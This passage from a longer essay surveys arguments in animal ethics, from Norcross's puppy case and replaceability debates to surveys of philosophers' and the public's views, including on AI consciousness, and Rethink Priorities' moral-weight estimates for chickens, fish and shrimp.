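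The agreement on factory farming could therefore disappear without anyone changing their theory. In *The New Animal Debate*, Lamey describes how Temple Grandin designs slaughterhouses without the loud noises, bright lights and shadows that frighten cattle. The animals walk in by themselves, and most lose consciousness moments before they die. If every stage of farming became that gentle, Regan would object as strongly as before, but many utilitarians would not.

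### Arguments that need no particular theory

Some philosophers have tried to turn the agreement about suffering into an argument that almost anyone could accept. In the simplest version, *Animals and ethics*, James Rachels (1998) describes the ban on causing suffering without sufficient justification as "one of the most basic moral principles, shared by virtually anyone". Meat production causes a great deal of suffering, and Rachels thought that our enjoyment of meat did not justify it, so he concluded that we should stop eating meat.

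Engel (2000), in *The Immorality of Eating Meat*, starts from sixteen beliefs he expects his readers to hold already. These include that causing animals unnecessary suffering is wrong, and that even a minimally decent person would help reduce such suffering if it took very little effort. Choosing a bean burrito over a beef taco takes very little effort, so Engel thinks his readers' own beliefs commit them to vegetarianism, even if they also believe that humans matter far more than animals. He is answering philosophers who dismiss Singer and Regan because their theories have flaws. Engel replies that every ethical theory has flaws, so the same reasoning would excuse any crime.

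In *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, Norcross (2004) imagines Fred, who loses the ability to taste chocolate after a car accident. The only remedy is cocoamone, a hormone found only in the brains of puppies that have suffered severely for months. Fred keeps twenty-six puppies in small cages in his basement, mutilates them without anaesthetic and kills one a week. He takes no pleasure in their pain and would gladly use another source if there were one. Almost everyone condemns him. Norcross argues that people who knowingly buy factory-farmed meat also pay for severe suffering just for a better taste.

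Fred could save his puppies by stopping, but one shopper may seem too insignificant to affect a huge industry. Norcross answers with invented figures. Suppose each customer eats 25 chickens a year, and the industry cuts production only when 10,000 customers have given up chicken. Someone who gives it up has a one in 10,000 chance of triggering the cut, but the cut would spare 10,000 × 25 = 250,000 birds a year. On average, then, each person who stops spares 25 birds a year, the same number they would have eaten.

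In *Meat Eating and Moral Responsibility*, Abbate (2020) argues that even meat eaters who know what happens on factory farms have a partial excuse that puppy torturers lack. That may be right, but an excuse reduces blame for an act without making the act permissible.

### What counts as necessary

All three arguments depend on an idea such as "unnecessary suffering" or "sufficient justification". The philosopher Stephen Clark complains in *The Pretext of "Necessary Suffering"* that people commonly say they accept the ban on unnecessary suffering but don't act on it. How much the ban forbids depends on how people define "necessary".

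Suffering could be called necessary whenever there is no other way to get what one wants. By that definition, Fred's puppies suffer necessarily. Engel uses a stricter definition, on which suffering is unnecessary unless it serves a good that outweighs it. This rules out Fred's excuse, but it requires comparing human pleasure with animal pain. Someone who gave animal pain little enough weight could accept all sixteen of Engel's beliefs and still eat pork.

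Such a person would have trouble condemning Fred, because a discount steep enough to excuse factory farming would excuse him too. Norcross argues that if torturing puppies for a taste is wrong, so is supporting factory farms, and that since torturing puppies is wrong, supporting factory farms is too. In what he calls the Texan's challenge, the Texan accepts the "if" but is certain that supporting factory farms is fine, and so concludes that torturing puppies is not wrong either and that our horror at Fred is only sentiment. Norcross has met people who respond this way. The response is consistent, but it is much more obvious that Fred acts wrongly than that factory farming is fine, so it makes more sense to give up the belief about factory farming.

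Carruthers can instead reject the comparison between puppies and pigs. On his account, Fred acts wrongly if, in a society that treats dogs as companions, hurting puppies reveals a cruel character. Buying pork may not reveal one. Norcross points out that several England footballers protested about South Korea's treatment of dogs and cats before the 2002 World Cup, but not about English farms. If the wrongness of Fred's act depended on local feeling, he could escape criticism by moving to a country where people felt differently about dogs. Carruthers accepts a very similar conclusion about people who strangle dogs for their meat. Gauthier would reject the argument at an earlier step, by denying that hurting an animal needs any justification in itself.

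Engel does have an argument that even Gauthier could accept, since two of Engel's sixteen beliefs are about protecting the environment for future generations. Engel reports that producing a kilocalorie of animal protein takes about 28 kilocalories of fossil energy, compared with about 3.3 for grain protein. People who cared only about humans could restrict livestock farming for that reason. But the argument would not apply to a farm that ran on clean energy, even if its hens lived in terrible conditions.

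DeGrazia (2009), in *Moral Vegetarianism from a Very Broad Basis*, divides ethical theories into those that give animals equal consideration, unequal consideration and none. He thinks that any theory in the first two groups forbids causing extensive, unnecessary harm to animals, so people with good alternatives should make every reasonable effort not to buy from factory farms. He says the same, more tentatively, about traditional family farms. Closing factory farms would eliminate jobs, but people would bear that loss only once, while the harm to animals would otherwise continue indefinitely. Tradition doesn't justify the farms either, since nobody would accept human sacrifice because a tribe had practised it for millennia.

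DeGrazia says that every reasonable view of animals' status supports his conclusion, but he does not count the third group, theories that give animals no standing, as reasonable. To rule them out, he describes an annual shoot in Hegins, Pennsylvania, where people released about 5,000 pigeons as targets and killed many of the wounded by stamping on them or tearing off their heads. He thinks the shooters obviously wronged the pigeons, whatever the effects on people. That is a good argument against these theories, but it makes his conclusion depend on this judgment about the pigeons rather than on agreement between all the theories.

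The case against factory farming is still strong, because rejecting it requires either denying that animals have moral standing or discounting their pain almost to nothing. These arguments do much less to settle whether harmful medical research is wrong, because its purpose can be as serious as saving a child. In *Eating animals the nice way*, McMahan (2008) imagines that painlessly killing one chimpanzee would provide organs to save two five-year-olds. He thinks most people would allow this, including most people who avoid meat for moral reasons. Regan would forbid it: "Lab animals are not our tasters; we are not their kings" (quoted in Palmer and Sandøe).

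### Can a new animal make up for a death?

Rachels's principle is about suffering, so it does not cover a pig that lives well and dies without pain. An old argument supports eating such a pig. The British essayist Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896 that "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", since few people would keep pigs if nobody ate them. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. It assumes that killing an animal is acceptable if it is replaced by one that has an equally pleasant life and would not otherwise have existed.

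Utilitarians disagree about this argument because they disagree about whose welfare counts. On the "total" view, we should produce as much welfare as possible, even by creating new beings to enjoy it. If we kill a pig that would have had five more good years, and its replacement gets five equally good ones, the total is the same. On the "prior existence" view, we should do what is best for those who exist already or will exist whatever we decide, so the replacement's happiness cannot make up for the first pig's death.

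The prior existence view seems better for the pig, but Singer thinks it fails in other cases. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which a woman learns that any child she conceives now will have a significant disability, but that a child conceived three months later will not. She conceives now anyway. Her child has a life worth living and could not have existed otherwise, so she has not made anyone worse off. Yet most people think she should have waited, apparently because the other child would have had a better life. If the lives of possible children can count in this way, it is harder to exclude the lives of possible pigs.

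But Singer also points out that the replaceability argument would justify much else. It would allow parents to order a clone of each newborn, altered so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's, give it a happy life, and kill it if their child needed an organ. The clone would exist because of the demand for organs, just as the pig exists because of the demand for bacon. The argument also doesn't support factory farms, where the animals' lives seem to be more of a burden to them than a benefit.

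Singer tries to limit replaceability to beings that are conscious but not self-aware. Such a being has no desires about its future, so a painless death frustrates none. A self-aware being may want to go on living, and a new being's satisfaction does not make up for frustrating that desire. In Singer's "debit" view, creating a desire is like creating a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. This would protect people from being replaced. But everyone has some unsatisfied desires, so every life would end slightly in debt, and Singer acknowledges the implication that it would have been better if none of us had been born. He avoids this by allowing that happiness is good whether or not anyone desires it.

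McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that Singer's solution fails. If the happiness in a new person's life can outweigh their unsatisfied desires, enough happiness in enough new people could outweigh one existing person's desire to live, and people would be replaceable. If happiness can never outweigh unsatisfied desires, it is wrong to have children.

Critics also attack the idea of replacement. *Against Animal Replaceability* objects that the new animal's life cannot justify the killing, because it results from killing and then breeding, not from the killing alone. This objection is convincing when a farmer has room for both the old pig and a new one, but less so when there is only enough food for one, because killing the old pig then makes the new one's life possible.

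### What a painless death takes away

The dispute over replacement depends partly on what an animal loses by dying. Palmer and Sandøe discuss Disposapup, a company imagined by the philosopher Michael Lockwood. It supplies families with puppies, kills them painlessly when the families go on holiday, and provides new ones when they return. The puppies have no long-term plans, so on Singer's account their deaths frustrate no desires about the future.

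Regan thinks that death harms the puppies anyway, because it deprives them of the good things the rest of their lives would have contained, even if they never foresaw or wanted those things. This is the deprivation account of death's badness, and it explains why a sudden, painless death can still be a serious harm.

In his 2008 essay, McMahan accepts that an animal loses its future when it dies but thinks the loss counts for less than a person's would. The animal's future usually contains fewer and lesser goods, and its psychological links to that future are weaker because it has few memories or intentions. McMahan still thinks the loss matters. We put pets through painful treatment to save their lives, which would make no sense if only their suffering mattered. If their future pleasures counted for almost nothing, it would be better to kill them painlessly before they could suffer.

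McMahan then considers what he calls benign carnivorism, in which farmers give animals good lives and kill them painlessly. He compares the interests at stake when one animal provides a meal for twenty people. Each person gains only a few minutes of the extra pleasure of eating meat instead of a good vegetarian meal. The animal loses several years of life, which would have included several meals a day and other pleasures. Even after heavily discounting the animal's interest, McMahan thinks it is clearly greater than the people's.

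A defender of benign carnivorism will reply that the animal would never have had those pleasures if people had not wanted to eat it. McMahan agrees that the animal's life was good for it, but he denies that providing that life entitles the owner to kill it, just as giving children life does not entitle parents to kill them. He also denies that a good practice justifies every act within it. Threatening nuclear retaliation might be justified if it prevented a war, but if the threat failed, destroying the enemy's cities for no purpose would still be wrong.

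This reasoning leads McMahan to an odd exception. If scientists could breed animals that died suddenly, in good health, when their meat tasted best, nobody would have to kill them, and he finds it hard to see what would be wrong with eating them. He is uneasy about this conclusion because it would seem wrong to create people programmed to die at fifty so that others could use their organs, and he cannot fully explain the difference.

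McMahan's case against benign carnivorism is persuasive because it does not require animals to have the same right to life as people. But it depends on weighing the goods in an animal's future, so anyone who thinks only present desires matter will reject it. By 2025, McMahan was defending a version of replaceability on which some animals, and some humans who are not self-aware, can be replaced in some circumstances.

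It is also uncertain which animals lack self-awareness. Lamey cites research suggesting that chickens have a rudimentary form of it, in which case even Singer's account might protect them. In *Vegetarianism*, Stuart Rachels (2011) argues that we should not kill animals, even humanely, because we do not know which of them have a right to life.

Even people who accept the same theory about killing can disagree about what to eat. Lamey describes an argument by Steven Davis, who starts from Regan's theory and points out that growing crops kills mice and other field animals. Davis claims that a diet including free-range beef would kill fewer animals than a purely plant-based one. Lamey thinks Davis has his figures wrong, and that killing a cow deliberately is worse than killing a mouse by accident. If Lamey were wrong on both points, Regan's followers would have a reason to eat some beef.

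### Opposite instructions about wild animals

Suppose biologists could wipe out a parasite that slowly kills young deer. Singer, Regan, Hursthouse, and Donaldson and Kymlicka all think a deer's suffering matters for its own sake, but their theories support different answers about whether the biologists should do it.

A utilitarian should want to reduce suffering whatever causes it, and so has as much reason to stop the parasite as to stop a cruel farmer. According to Palmer and Sandøe, the usual utilitarian argument for caution is that interfering with natural systems may cause more suffering over time. For example, more fawns might survive the parasite and then starve. If biologists could show that this prediction was false, a utilitarian would have to support the project.

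Regan thinks rights protect animals only against moral agents. A lion does not violate an antelope's rights by killing it, nor does a parasite violate a deer's, so on his theory the deer's rights give nobody a duty to treat it. Donaldson and Kymlicka would ask whether the treatment left the deer free to live independently, and Hursthouse would regard the plan to treat it as arrogant.

Contractualists could demand more help for wild animals than Regan does. Donald VanDeVeer, like Rowlands, argues that people behind Rawls's veil should not know their species. Animal Ethics, an advocacy group, points out that humans are a tiny proportion of all sentient beings. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them would almost certainly not be human, and would want rules requiring people to help wild animals.

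Conservationists may object for a different reason. According to Palmer and Sandøe, Holmes Rolston thinks a species has value in itself, beyond the interests of its members. On such a view, driving the parasite to extinction would destroy something valuable even if no individual parasite could feel anything.

Palmer and Sandøe find both the utilitarian position and Regan's troubling. They think Regan's seems to require too little help, even for distant people in need, while the utilitarian position may require too much interference with nature. The dispute also limits the case that inclusion is a robust bet. Giving wild animals moral standing does not settle whether to intervene, and a large programme to reduce their suffering would not be robust, because the theories disagree about it and it would not be a safe choice.

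### Is agreement between theories evidence?

Rowlands rested his case for animals on support from every major ethical theory. According to Lamey, philosophers have now defended animals using utilitarianism, rights theory, contractualism, virtue ethics and Kantianism. How much this support should persuade anyone depends on how philosophers reached their conclusions from each theory.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a theory is twice as likely to condemn a wrong practice as a permissible one. Someone who starts with even odds that a practice is wrong, and then learns that five independent theories condemn it, should move to odds of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. If all five verdicts came from one shared intuition, they would count as one piece of evidence, and the odds would be 2 to 1, or about 67%. If philosophers would have adjusted each theory until it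 condemned the practice whether or not it was wrong, the agreement would be no evidence, and the odds would stay even.

Agreement on cruelty comes in large part from shared intuitions and from theorists adjusting their theories to fit them. Carruthers looked for a contractualist objection to torturing animals because his theory would have been hard to believe without one. Many care ethicists extended their theory to animals we never meet because they disliked what it had implied before. On killing, Palmer and Sandøe report that Singer and other utilitarians gave self-awareness special importance because they did not want to say that people were replaceable.

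Revising a theory in this way can be reasonable. Most people are more certain that torturing a cat is wrong than they are of any ethical theory, so a theory that implied otherwise would probably be mistaken. But then the judgment about the cat is evidence for the theories, and their agreement adds little support for that judgment.

The agreement on factory farming is better evidence, because many who share it have no obvious wish to reach that conclusion. McMahan thinks our intuitions about animals are "contaminated by self-interest and irrational religious belief". Self-interest gives most people a reason to think that cheap meat is acceptable, so it cannot easily explain why Scruton, who defended hunting and beef, condemned battery farms. Kagan condemns factory farming too, although he ranks people well above hens. Both share Singer's belief that an animal's pain is bad for the animal,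 so their verdicts are not independent evidence for that belief. But their agreement does show that someone who holds it can be wrong about much else in ethics and still be right about factory farms.

Counting how many theories agree can also mislead, because philosophers choose which versions to develop. Lamey recounts that in the 1980s and 1990s, R. G. Frey argued from utilitarianism, Carruthers from contractualism and P. T. Leahy from Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy that society's treatment of animals was broadly defensible. Someone who read only their books in 1992 could have concluded that very different theories all supported animal farming.

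## What surveys of philosophers and the public show

Surveys are a better guide to what the profession thinks about animals than a count of books, because philosophers who write books about animals usually have strong views about them. Surveys also include philosophers who have never written on the subject, as well as members of the public unfamiliar with it. They measure how common an opinion is, but not what an ethical theory implies, because people's views about meat may have little to do with the theory they accept.

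### Philosophers on eating animals

In October and November 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take a survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. One question was whether it is "permissible to eat animals and/or animal products in ordinary circumstances". According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 48% accepted or leaned towards omnivorism (eating both is permissible), 26% vegetarianism (eating only the products is permissible), and 18% veganism (eating neither is permissible). Some people chose more than one answer. Of all who answered, 47% chose omnivorism alone, and 40% chose only vegetarianism or only veganism.

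Philosophers are fairly evenly split over eating meat, but this doesn't mean that half of them deny animals moral standing. Scruton and Noddings both think an animal's suffering matters, yet both would have had to answer "omnivorism". The phrase "ordinary circumstances" is ambiguous too. Someone who objects only to factory farms might think of a cow on good pasture and accept meat, or think of a supermarket and reject it. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers, who ran the survey, accept the complaint that their answer options often overlapped and left out some views.

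Another question, on environmental ethics, came closer to moral standing. 51% of respondents favoured a non-anthropocentric view, on which non-humans matter too, and 42% an anthropocentric one. But the question covers rivers and species as well as animals, so a utilitarian who cares about every sentient being and nothing else might not know which answer to pick.

The respondents who object to eating animals are not all consequentialists, all deontologists or all virtue ethicists. The published percentages don't show what share of each theory's supporters object, but they are enough to calculate some minimums. About 713 respondents chose only vegetarianism or only veganism, and 532 endorsed consequentialism, the family of theories that includes Singer's. Even if all 532 consequentialists objected to eating animals, at least 713 − 532 = 181 objectors did not endorse consequentialism. By the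 same subtraction, at least 155 did not endorse deontology and at least 69 did not endorse virtue ethics.

The survey's published list of the strongest correlations between answers goes down to about 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It includes a correlation of 0.42 between consequentialism and willingness to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, but none between any normative theory and answers about eating animals. Any such link must therefore be fairly weak.

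The link between philosophers' ethical theories and their views on meat could be weak because the theories converge, or because philosophers make up their minds about meat without consulting a theory. A Kantian who avoids meat may have been persuaded by Korsgaard, or may have given it up at fifteen after seeing a film about slaughterhouses. Veganism is more common among younger philosophers (a correlation of 0.27 with year of birth), which gives some support to the second explanation, since no theory implies different duties for people born later. But younger philosophers may also have met better arguments for animals during their training.

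Among specialists in normative ethics, 49% endorsed vegetarianism, veganism or both, only slightly higher than the 45% of all respondents who did. The low response rate may not matter much here, because correcting for the gender and specialism of those who replied changes the figures on meat by less than one percentage point. The narrowness of the sample matters more, since over half of the respondents worked in the United States and most described themselves as analytic philosophers. The survey therefore provides little evidence about philosophers in other traditions, such as those who work on ubuntu.

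### Which beings philosophers think are conscious

PhilPapers also asked which groups have at least some conscious members, and 1,092 philosophers answered.

| Group | Accept or lean towards | Reject or lean against |
|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95% | 0.2% |
| Cats | 89% | 4% |
| Newborn babies | 84% | 5% |
| Fish | 65% | 15% |
| Future AI systems | 39% | 27% |
| Flies | 35% | 38% |
| Worms | 24% | 47% |
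| Plants | 7% | 80% |
| AI systems in 2020 | 3% | 82% |

Very few philosophers deny that cats are conscious, so most of the 48% who accept eating meat cannot be relying on the idea that animals feel nothing. They must think that killing or using a conscious animal can be permissible, which is a moral claim. Whether fish and insects are conscious is also disputed, so people who agreed that every conscious being has moral standing could still disagree about whether a fly has it.

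Slightly more of the surveyed philosophers were willing to attribute consciousness to cats than to newborn babies. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to use consciousness to justify giving moral consideration to all humans but no animals.

The figures for AI need more caution. Philosophers gave these answers two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the 3% does not describe opinion about the systems of 2026. About a third neither accepted nor rejected consciousness in future systems. The question also leaves out agency, the other basis for moral standing, which might allow an AI system to count without being conscious.

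### What ethicists think and what they eat

*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust 2011) reports a survey of professors in five US states, conducted in early 2009. Of those contacted, 58% replied: 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. They rated "regularly eating the meat of mammals such as beef or pork" on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, and later in the survey reported what they ate themselves.

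| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated eating mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Reported never eating mammals | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Average meals with mammal meat per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

The ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but the difference in what they had eaten the evening before was small and only marginally significant. The answers about the last meal are probably the most reliable, because some people seem to have understated their usual consumption. Among those who reported eating meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the evening before. If their reports were accurate, the figure should have been at most about 14%, or one evening in seven.

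The gap was especially wide among younger women in philosophy. Of female philosophers born in 1960 or later, 81% rated eating mammals as bad, compared with 7% of men outside philosophy born before 1960. Yet 38% of those women had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal.

Moral views did make some difference. Across all the groups, 27% of those who rated eating mammals as bad had eaten mammal meat the evening before, compared with 47% of everyone else. But much of the difference came from strict vegetarians. Schwitzgebel (2010) reports in a blog post on the same survey, *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad About All That Meat They Eat*, that among people who ate any mammal meat, those who disapproved of it ate about as much as those who did not.

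These results make the ethicists' opinion slightly better evidence. Since 60% condemned eating mammals and only 27% never ate them, at least a third of the ethicists condemned something they did themselves. They were not merely justifying their own diets, as people who enjoy meat have a motive to do. But many may not have taken their answer very seriously, since rating a practice "somewhat morally bad" did not require them to change what they ate. People who already worry about animals may also be more likely to become ethicists, in which case studying ethics may not have changed their minds.

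In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They too found that ethicists behaved no better than other academics on most issues, but vegetarianism was an exception. The ethicists held stricter views about meat and reported eating accordingly, so the gap between ethicists' views and their diets does not appear in every group of ethicists.

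### Harming a few to save more

Surveys about meat combine several questions, including whether animals suffer on farms and whether one shopper makes a difference. In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (2021), the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues isolated a more basic question by asking 4,662 participants across ten studies about harming a few individuals to save a larger number of the same kind. Participants found this more acceptable when the individuals were animals than when they were humans.

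The difference arose partly because participants thought animals suffered less and had simpler minds. But it remained when the researchers described the animals as more mentally capable than some of the humans and able to suffer more. Species itself seems to have influenced the participants' judgments.

Participants' resistance to sacrificing individuals was strongest for humans and weakened through dogs, chimpanzees and pigs to inanimate objects. This does not fit Nozick's division very well, because the resistance did not simply disappear outside our species. It looks more like the graded rights that Kagan defends. But Kagan ranks beings by mental capacities and puts great apes above dogs, while the participants protected dogs more than chimpanzees. A relational theory can explain this, since people live with dogs. Ordinary moral opinion seems to combine elements of several theories, so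 its support for a conclusion about animals should not count as support from any one theory.

### Public opinion on animals

Few people seem to think that animals do not matter at all. yumda's *Is it okay to eat animals?* describes a University of Göttingen study that grouped people by the positions in animal ethics they accepted. Only a very small group rejected all the positions, and its members ate a lot of animal products. Three other groups supported animal welfare but gave farm animals slightly fewer rights than pets. A pig and a dog have similar capacities, so these groups were either taking people's relationships with animals into account or being inconsistent.

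Diet is an unreliable guide to a person's ethical theory. Faunalytics' *Ethical Profiling Of Vegans, Vegetarians, And Meat-Eaters*, a summary by a research group that serves animal advocates, reports that some vegetarians chose few answers based on animal rights, perhaps because they avoided meat for their health. Meat-eaters who ate fewer kinds of meat were more likely to choose answers based on rights or relationships. People who had been vegan for longer chose more rights-based answers. The diet may strengthen the belief, or people with weaker convictions may give up the diet sooner.

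Polls find broad support for protecting animals within farming. Faunalytics' *Where The United Arab Emirates Stands On Protecting Farmed Animals* reports that 89% of respondents in that country agreed that the law should set minimum standards for farmed animals' space, feeding, watering and veterinary treatment. In a US poll by YouGov, 48% said that clean and comfortable living conditions were very important in deciding whether eating an animal is morally acceptable. People who answer this way give animals' interests some weight without rejecting using animals. They would be on the third step of the ladder at most, and some might be lower, since a person could want clean farms for the sake of human health.

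Support for more radical measures is harder to interpret. In 2017, the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies the moral circle, asked US adults whether they agreed with a series of statements:

- 49% supported a ban on factory farming.
- 47% supported a ban on slaughterhouses.
- 33% supported a ban on animal farming.
- 97.5% agreed that eating animals or being vegetarian is a personal choice, and that nobody has the right to tell them which to do.

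At least 45% must therefore have agreed both that slaughterhouses should be illegal and that eating animals is nobody else's business. A ban on slaughterhouses would largely remove that choice. Many respondents were probably expressing a dislike of slaughter rather than endorsing a law whose effects they had considered. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2021) again found majority discomfort with the industry in 2020, and strong support for banning slaughterhouses. The discomfort looks stable, but it is poor evidence that almost half of Americans hold anything like Regan's view.

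Beliefs about what animals feel only partly shape these attitudes. Faunalytics' *Views On Animals Shaped By Cultural And Personal Factors* draws on research in 23 countries and recommends that advocates also address the beliefs that meat is natural, normal, necessary and nice. A person can hold any of these beliefs and still accept that animals have moral standing, although whether meat is necessary would affect how much suffering is justified in producing it.

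### Public opinion on AI systems

There is less evidence about AI, and it becomes outdated faster. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 3,500 US adults from 2021 and 2023. By 2023, about a fifth of respondents believed that some existing AI systems were sentient. Most respondents (71%) agreed that sentient AI systems deserved respect, but only 38% supported giving them legal rights.

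As with animals, people seem much more willing to grant AI some moral consideration than strong rights. But the questions about respect and rights were about sentient AI, so the answers do not show how many people would include an AI agent that could reason but felt nothing. In the same research, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. Some supporters may have feared such systems, while others may have wanted to prevent their suffering.

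## How estimates of animals' moral weight depend on ethical theory

Most people in these surveys gave animals some weight, but the surveys did not measure how much. A donor choosing between protecting children from malaria and getting hens out of cages needs at least a rough answer. Some researchers therefore try to estimate an animal's moral weight, the number by which we should multiply its welfare to compare it with a human's.

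### From a hen to a number

An estimate of this kind has to answer five questions:

1. How likely is the animal to be sentient?
2. If it is sentient, how wide is its welfare range? This is the distance between the best and worst it can fare at any one time, relative to a human's.
3. What does welfare consist of? It might be only pleasure and pain, or it might also include things like friendship and knowledge.
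4. Does the same amount of welfare count for less in a being of lower moral status?
5. May we add up the welfare of many animals and weigh the total against a human's?

Whether an animal is sentient is mainly a factual question, while what welfare is, how much status matters and whether to add up welfare are ethical questions. An animal's welfare range depends on both facts and ethics, because estimating it requires first deciding what welfare is.

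The best-known estimates come from the Moral Weight Project, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran from May 2021 to October 2022. The philosopher Bob Fischer led the project, which covered eleven farmed species, from pigs to silkworms. *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* lists four assumptions: utilitarianism, hedonism (only pleasure and pain affect welfare), symmetry (a being can fare as badly as it can fare well) and unitarianism (equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them). Because the researchers assumed answers to the ethical questions, they only had to estimate how intensely animals can feel pleasure and pain.

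Rethink Priorities gives an example of how a charity could use the result. Suppose a chicken's welfare range is 10% of a human's. In a conventional cage, the average hen is halfway to its worst possible state, and in a cage-free barn it is a quarter of the way. Moving a hen to the barn for a year improves its life by 25% of the negative half of its range, which is worth 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 of a year of healthy human life. On these figures, moving forty hens for a year does as much good as giving one person an extra healthy year.

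A welfare range of one-third means that a chicken's best and worst experiences are about a third as intense as a human's, not that three chickens are worth one person. Total welfare also depends on lifespan, so an animal with half a human's welfare range that lives ten years could have only a sixteenth of the total welfare of a human who lives eighty.

### How the choice of model changes the priorities

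Nobody can directly measure how intensely an animal feels. The researchers assumed that pleasure and pain evolved to help animals learn and make decisions, and searched the scientific literature for more than 90 traits related to those functions. After adjusting for the chance that each species feels nothing, their middle estimates were 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens and 0.031 for shrimp. These estimates were very uncertain, with plausible values ranging from 0.002 to 0.869 for chickens and from 0 to 1.149 for shrimp.

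Fischer's later book on comparing welfare across species averages three models. The equality model gives every species the same welfare range as humans. The neurophysiological model uses the number and density of neurons. The simple additive model counts how many traits on a list a species has.

Rethink Priorities has since used these averages in an exercise on dividing money among chickens, fish, shrimp and insects, and compared them with ranges based on neurophysiology alone. The table shows each range multiplied by the exercise's estimate of how many animals $1 million could help.

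| Animal | Animals helped | Mean range | Product | Range from neurophysiology alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 50 million | 0.46 | 23 million | 0.037 | 1.85 million |
| Fish | 5 million | 0.34 | 1.7 million | 0.00084 | 4,200 |
| Shrimp | 1.5 billion | 0.2 | 300 million | 0.00088 | 1.32 million |
| Insects | 1 billion | 0.2 | 200 million | 0.00057 | 570,000 |

These products leave out the chance that a project fails or that the animals feel nothing. The exercise included both, and the pattern was the same. The mean ranges strongly favoured shrimp and insects, even for a very cautious funder, while the neurophysiological ranges strongly favoured chickens. Both sets of weights assume hedonism and equal status, so the reversal comes from a disagreement about how brains produce feelings, not from ethical theory.

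Averaging gives more influence to models that produce large numbers, so one such model can dominate the result. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the neurophysiological model and 10% confident in the equality model. Their average range for shrimp is 0.9 × 0.00088 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1, and their average for chickens is about 0.13. Multiplying these averages by the numbers of animals in the table gives shrimp a total more than twenty times that of chickens, even though this person is 90% confident in a model that gives chickens the larger total.

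The credences therefore need good justification. Fischer's book assigns 60% to the additive model, 30% to the neurophysiological model and 10% to the equality model. Commenting on *Discussions of p(sentience) of small animals miss the point*, Vasco Grilo objects that such figures are close to arbitrary. He imagines asking seven-year-olds which exponent describes how gravity weakens with distance. The correct answer is −2, but if 20% chose −20 and another 20% chose −200, the average would be about −45, and the sensible conclusion would be that the children don't know the exponent.

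Grilo prefers to assume that welfare ranges rise with the number of neurons raised to some power, and considers any power from 0 to 2 reasonable. Depending on the power, stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter could be anywhere from about a millionth to more than a million times as cost-effective as the best human health charities. Derek Shiller, a philosopher who worked on the exercise, replies that the intensity of pain may depend on its role in an animal's mind, such as how strongly it grabs attention, rather than on the amount of brain tissue involved. On this view, a shrimp's small brain makes it less likely to feel anything, but any pain it does feel could be intense.

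Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, also criticises the additive model. The model counts both shrimp and bonobos as social, although bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. An animal can also score poorly just because few scientists have studied it. Fischer agreed about these limitations, called the models "toy models" and said he had never taken the precise numbers very seriously. He added that the errors don't all bias the estimates the same way, since more research would probably raise the estimates for fish and flies, while measuring degrees of sociality would lower some others. His main defence is that, given hedonism, we should not assume differences between species that we cannot justify. That is a reasonable starting point for chickens, but it raises the estimate for shrimp because we know so little about them.

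*Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* argues that the project's assumptions would make microorganisms matter more than all animals combined, but reports that Fischer does not think the method applies to such simple organisms. Organisations that use moral weights have been cautious about changing them. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) kept its existing weights for its 2025 recommendations while testing alternatives that account for animals' smaller welfare ranges. The alternatives tended to favour pigs and salmon over laying hens, but ACE did not think they would have changed its recommendations.

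People also disagree about whether shrimp are sentient. *The shrimp bet* points out that there is little direct evidence of pain in the main farmed species, *Litopenaeus vannamei*. In a 2021 review, Jonathan Birch and his colleagues had low confidence in six of the eight signs of sentience they looked for in that species. Fischer replied that related crustaceans show more of these signs, and that it would be surprising if this species had lost the capacity. But even large changes in the probability of sentience affect a shrimp's moral weight less than the choice of model does. Fischer's book gives shrimp a 40% chance of sentience. Cutting that to 20% would halve a shrimp's moral weight, whereas switching from the mean range to the neurophysiological one would divide it by more than 200.

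### Replacing hedonism and equal status

On an objective-list theory, goods such as friendship, knowledge and meaningful work make a life better apart from any pleasure they bring. Humans can have more of these goods than hens, so a hen's welfare range would be smaller relative to a human's. A desire theory, on which welfare consists of getting what one wants, could have a similar effect if human desires are richer.

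Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* tries to limit the size of this effect with the case of Tortured Tim, who has friends, love and knowledge but is in extreme pain. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Tim's other goods do not make his life good on balance while the torture lasts, so they add less than the pain takes away.
2. If pain accounts for half of the range that pleasure and pain give him, the other goods widen that range by less than half.
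3. Torture may also have deprived him of some goods, such as control over his life. Allowing for these might double his original range.
4. There may be other bad things besides pain, such as being violated. If they matter as much as the other goods, his range might triple.

A chicken whose range was 0.1 under hedonism would then have a range of about 0.03. Rethink Priorities also considers a tenfold reduction, to be cautious. The critical essay *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* similarly estimates that assuming hedonism favours animals by a factor of 1.5 to 10.

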